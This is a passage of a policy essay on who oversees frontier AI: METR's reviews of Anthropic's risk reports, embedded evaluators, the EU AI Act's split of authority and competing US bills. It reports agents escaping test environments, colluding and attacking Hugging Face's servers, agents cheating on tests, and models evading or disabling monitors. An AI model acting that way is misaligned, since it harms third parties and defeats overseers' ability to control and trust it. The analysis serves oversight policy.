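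The reason for the verdict matters as much as the verdict itself. For example, if three independent protections each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time, but if only the first one works, the chance of disaster is 10%. Here the first protection is the models' limited ability, which Anthropic is working to remove with every new model. The protections may also fail together, because a model skilled enough to do covert harm would probably be better at passing alignment tests and avoiding monitors.

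Anthropic's public report left out examples that METR had read in the internal version. METR said in its review that those examples led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the details, since an attacker could use a description of what a monitor misses.

METR wrote this review under older terms. The review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear, but the veto can still do harm, because an evaluator who knows that a company can block a review has a reason to soften the draft first.

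A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed on 5 November, after METR had seen much more of Anthropic's private data. It concerns the danger that AI could speed up AI research beyond what people can manage. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The greater access may have helped METR reach that view, but the two reviews covered different subjects, so comparing them cannot show how much. Anthropic wrote the threshold, and METR has no power to enforce it.

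### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so examiners work on site, where they can notice dangerous behaviour early. Clubic reports that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

The largest difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. They also have the backing of a regulator that can order the bank to change its conduct. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant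 with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports and before METR published its two critical reviews. Those reviews are some evidence that METR's staff will criticise a company where they have friends. They don't refute the point about authority, because Anthropic could still end the arrangement after a report it disliked. Doing so would be embarrassing and might break the pledge under the White House Accord, but the accord is voluntary.

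Inspectors can fail even with a regulator behind them. The NRC was one of the strongest regulators in the country, but its resident inspectors at Davis-Besse overlooked warning signs for years. METR has one advantage over bank examiners, whose findings normally stay confidential. It can publish, so investors, legislators and the public can put pressure on a company even if no agency does.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. An examiner can check a bank's capital against a legal minimum, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and training may have taught models to do well on the existing tests. Cotra therefore wants companies to make the evidence public so that researchers can develop standards by debating it. Bills in Congress that would place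 government evaluators inside AI companies face the same problem, because an official with the power to stop a model still needs a way to tell when to stop it.

That is a good reason to be cautious about certifying a model as safe, but a weaker reason to leave evaluators without any power in an emergency. In the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were communicating with each other, and hundreds of them were attacking another company's computers. Recognising this as a problem did not require a subtle judgement about the agents' goals. It would have been reasonable to give an embedded evaluator who saw it the right to pause the test for a day while someone found out why it was happening.

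## Laws and bills that divide authority over one AI model

Outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic see what the companies have agreed to show them, but the European Commission can legally demand records from both companies. On 6 November 2026, the Commission asked both companies about AI agents that had escaped from test environments, including those that attacked Hugging Face. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the AI Act requires. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

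The United States has no federal law written for the most advanced AI models. Members of Congress have proposed several, which differ over who would inspect a model, who could block it and whether states could keep their own rules.

### How the EU separates models from products

The AI Act treats general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, separately from AI systems, the products through which people use them. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive power to enforce the duties of model developers. National market surveillance authorities supervise most systems. These authorities are often regulators that already know the field, such as a financial supervisor for a bank's software.

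Article 75 of the Act makes an exception by having the AI Office supervise both the model and the system when one company, or companies in the same group, developed them. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It therefore supervises OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok account on X. National authorities still supervise AI in medical devices, other regulated products and critical infrastructure, as well as AI systems for police, borders, banks and courts, even if the model and the system have the same developer.

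EU legislators widened this exception in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that amended the Act, gives coherence as the main reason. The exceptions exist mostly because a specialist regulator already supervises those fields.

A national authority that suspects ChatGPT of breaking the Act must ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act, which is a long time when a harm spreads as fast as Grok's sexualised images did. In the meantime, national authorities can use other laws, as Ireland's privacy regulator did against X.

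The amending law also limits how the Commission's departments can use each other's evidence. Officials may use information from a Digital Services Act case in an AI Act case only if the company agrees, and the same applies in reverse. Staff investigating Grok under one law could therefore need a document that their colleagues hold under the other, and X could refuse to let them use it. The rule protects companies from officials who demand records for one purpose and use them for another, but it can create a gap in oversight within the Commission.

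### What the AI Office can do now, and what has to wait

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over model developers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

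The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission asked developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August.

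The AI Office may not have enough staff to use its powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for model supervision by 2030.

The Act also exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. OpenAI used the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack only internally, so it could argue that the exemption applies. The Commission could reply that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and that breaking into another company's servers goes beyond laboratory testing.

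National authorities have to wait longer for their main powers because the rules for high-risk systems have been delayed. Negotiators agreed to the delay on 6 May 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and it took effect in late July.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
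| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. National authorities can already enforce the Act's bans and transparency rules on the systems they supervise. But until December 2027, the EU can order changes to a model more easily than enforce safety requirements on a hospital product that uses the model.

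### A hospital triage tool

Suppose a Spanish firm builds software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. It runs on a general-purpose model from an American developer, and a public hospital in Madrid uses it. The Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. Once the high-risk rules apply, the rights divide as follows, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026):

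| Who | Records | Fixing the fault | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's market surveillance authority | The tool's documents and test data, and its source code if those are not enough | Can order the firm to correct the tool within 15 working days at most | Can take the tool off the Spanish market |
| AI Office | The model's documents, and access to the model itself | Can require the developer to meet its duties or reduce a systemic risk | Can require withdrawal of the model throughout the EU |
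| Equality body | The authority's documents on the tool | Can ask the authority to test the tool | None |
| Patient | The hospital's explanation of the tool's part in a significant decision | Can complain to the authority | None |

The hospital can stop using the tool at any time, so it can act faster than any of the others, but it may not know that anything is wrong. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use them, while users know the use but may be unaware of the weaknesses. The firm between the developer and the user may be smaller and less technically capable than the developer.

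If the developer updates its model and the tool begins to underrate chest pain in women, the Spanish authority can see the tool's test results but may be unable to tell whether the tool or the model is at fault. It must first try to get the missing information itself. If that fails, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to provide whatever it considers relevant. The tool could rank thousands of patients in that time if the hospital keeps using it.

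The Act requires the overseers to involve each other at several points:

- The Spanish authority must inform the equality body of a risk to fundamental rights and cooperate with it.
- If the tool meets every requirement but is still dangerous, the authority must consult the equality body before ordering changes.
- If Spain withdraws the tool, it must notify the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object.
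- If anyone objects, the Commission consults Spain and the companies. It has six months from Spain's notification to decide whether the withdrawal was justified.
- Before testing the model, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

The Spanish authority has no power over the model itself, so other firms' products could keep the same fault after the authority withdraws this tool. The AI Office has power over the model, but it can require a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk to the EU. A fault in how a model assesses chest pain might not count as such a risk. Unless the developer has broken one of its other duties, the AI Office may have to rely on persuading it to fix the fault.

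The tool is probably also a medical device, so Spain's device regulator would normally act as the market surveillance authority. It could use the correction and withdrawal procedures in device law if they protect patients as well as the AI Act's procedures do. The firm would report a patient's death under device law and a breach of fundamental rights under the AI Act. If the tool's bias against women led to a death, the firm might have to file both reports about the same patient.

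If the American developer had built the tool itself, the AI Office would supervise it unless it was a medical device, in which case the Spanish regulator would still supervise it. The Commission has proposed changing the law on devices again. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that, under this proposal, AI devices would stay within the AI Act but be exempt from its high-risk requirements, though the Commission could add specific rules later.

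Even after 2027, some hospitals will use tools that do not meet the new requirements. A tool already on the market when the rules begin has to comply only if its maker significantly changes the design. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### What the United States can require today

Few governments outside the EU can require much of a model developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 countries without a leading AI developer. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law. Almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate AI could act on their findings, and only the EU required developers to have their models evaluated.

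The United States has the leading developers, but its testing body, CAISI, also lacks powers of its own because Congress has never granted it any. It tests models under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government and does not claim to be an independent evaluator. CAISI can report a danger to the Commerce Department, but the department must then act under some other law, as it did when it used export controls against Fable 5.

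President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 also relies on cooperation. It directed agencies to set a classified threshold for the most capable models and to design a voluntary framework for them. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and AI Central's *Free to Build* reports that the White House shelved it in May after lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) warns that developers may not know where the classified threshold lies. A company could therefore struggle to predict whether officials will ask for its next model.

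California's SB 53 covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the largest developers must also publish safety frameworks. The law lets the state punish a company that fails to report but gives the state no power to take a model offline.

According to research by Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, SB 53 does not require developers to report near misses, or require anyone to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. If a model tried and failed to disable its monitoring 50 times, the state might never learn of this worrying pattern.

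New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. Illinois will require developers of the most advanced models to hire independent auditors, and California will start approving and overseeing organisations that verify AI risks, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026).

### The bills in Congress

The most detailed federal proposal was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. It would have established CAISI in law, with $100 million a year to oversee evaluations. It would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models, though states could still have regulated how people use them.

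AI Central's *Passing The Buck* reports that Democrats and civil society groups opposed that bar on state laws, while Republicans and industry groups wanted it to cover more of them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its effect on state laws made it harmful overall. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident supports that concern. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it left out models that deceive their developers' monitors, which the definition in California's SB 53 includes. If the draft had displaced SB 53, companies might no longer have had to report such deception to anyone.

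On 23 July the sponsors introduced only the core of the draft, as the FRONTIER Act, with four more members from both parties. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, wrote that the bill would override new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosure for the most advanced models. Trahan has since revised the bill.

By early December, Congress had three main proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic also gave lawmakers its own draft bill, described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

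| Proposal | Who inspects | Who may block a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Independent evaluators | The commerce secretary can suspend development or deployment | Overrides new state laws on auditing, incidents and disclosure |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations under a new Commerce regulator, without binding federal safety standards | The government | Stronger state laws survive |
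| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Evaluations under a new Commerce regulator | The government, which must approve an advanced model before release | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government, which could also limit how fast capabilities grow | Stronger state laws survive |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with Commerce, whom the companies may pay | A federal judge in Washington, if Commerce asks | Overrides some state laws |

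Slaughter and May also mention an AI Kill Switch Act, which they count among more than 1,800 AI bills in state legislatures. Its title suggests a power to shut models down, but they do not say who would hold it.

If a model's test results were ambiguous, the MONITOR Act would block its release until the government approved it, while Anthropic's draft would allow its sale until Commerce persuaded a judge to stop it. According to CNA, Commerce would have to show that the model could foreseeably and imminently cause losses above $1 billion, or kill or badly hurt over 50 people. Only harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control would count.

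Ramzanali and Lenhart report that critics doubt anyone would ever meet this standard, and that Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft. The critics have a point. At Davis-Besse, the NRC wanted proof of a leak that it could get only by shutting the reactor down, and Commerce could face a similar problem if the proof of an imminent catastrophe were in a company's internal records.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how the proposals might work in practice. A rule requiring approval before release would not have covered OpenAI's research model, because OpenAI never released it. Government evaluators inside the company might have noticed the agents during the attack, if they had access to the right logs. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge that agents trying to cheat on a test could cause a billion dollars in damage.

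Anthropic's draft would require evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, which fills one gap in the company's own agreements with them. But the 72 hours would start when the evaluator finished its assessment, which could be weeks after it first noticed the danger. The drafters could fix this by starting the 72 hours when an evaluator has good reason to believe the danger is real.

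### A FINRA for AI

In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that AI companies belong to a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US stockbrokers. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake.

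FINRA is a private body, but brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rule changes. The SEC also inspects FINRA and hears appeals from firms and brokers FINRA has punished. FINRA also enforces securities laws that Congress passed, so its members cannot vote to relax the most important rules.

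The AI proposal currently has no counterpart to the SEC. CAISI cannot approve an industry body's rules or overturn its decisions, and no federal AI safety law exists for such a body to enforce. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official whom Ramzanali and Lenhart quote, argues that self-regulation can be a small part of a wider framework but cannot replace one. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC overseeing it.

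An industry body for AI would also have far fewer members than FINRA, which oversees thousands of firms and can expel one without much effect on its budget. If five companies funded the AI body, expelling one would cut its income by a fifth on average. INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspector, shows that companies can police each other when an accident at one could ruin them all. But INPO works alongside the NRC, which can close a reactor if peer pressure fails.

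One of the Commerce regulators in the bills could fill the SEC's role. Congress would need to give it the power to reject the industry's rules, inspect the industry body and punish a company directly. Without those powers, an AI company could leave the industry body if it disliked a decision.

### One lead authority or several

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create one expert technology agency to cover safety tests, competition and data protection. They compare the current mix of old laws and quick fixes to badly written software that becomes harder to repair with every addition. A company with one regulator knows whom to tell when something goes wrong and cannot receive contradictory orders from two agencies.

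The shortage of experts is perhaps the best argument for a single authority. Hatheway notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. If 27 EU countries each tried to hire a team that could examine an advanced model, most would probably fail. The United Kingdom has spread the work across regulators. In January 2026 its government asked 19 of them to publish plans for handling AI in their own fields, and many may need the same few specialists.

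The main risk of a single authority is that nobody else can correct its mistakes. Anthropic's draft would forbid every federal agency except Commerce from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. If Commerce misjudged a danger, or its leaders were reluctant to upset an important company, no other federal agency could suspend the model. Slaughter and May describe worries that a few officials' personalities already influence federal decisions about AI. Concentrating the legal power in one department could increase that influence.

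Specialist regulators also notice different problems. A medicines regulator, for example, is more likely than a model expert to recognise that a triage tool is underrating heart attacks. States add protection by acting before Congress does, as California and New York did when they passed reporting laws while Congress was still debating. A federal law that sets a minimum and lets states go further would preserve that protection, although companies would have to follow more than one set of rules.

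The EU's division of labour is reasonable for this purpose because it assigns models to people who understand models and hospital tools to people who understand hospitals. Its weakness is that when the AI Office is slow or declines to act on a system it alone supervises, the national authority receives an explanation but cannot step in under the AI Act. A better rule would let that authority impose a brief restriction in its own country if the AI Office had not answered an urgent request within a few days. The Commission could still lift the restriction if it proved unjustified.

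Congressional politics may decide how US law divides authority over AI before these arguments are resolved. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and their leaders have discussed a special committee on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. Doran found that such rivalries between committees explain much of the duplication among existing US agencies. If the lobbying succeeds, several committees could each write AI laws that put a different agency in charge.
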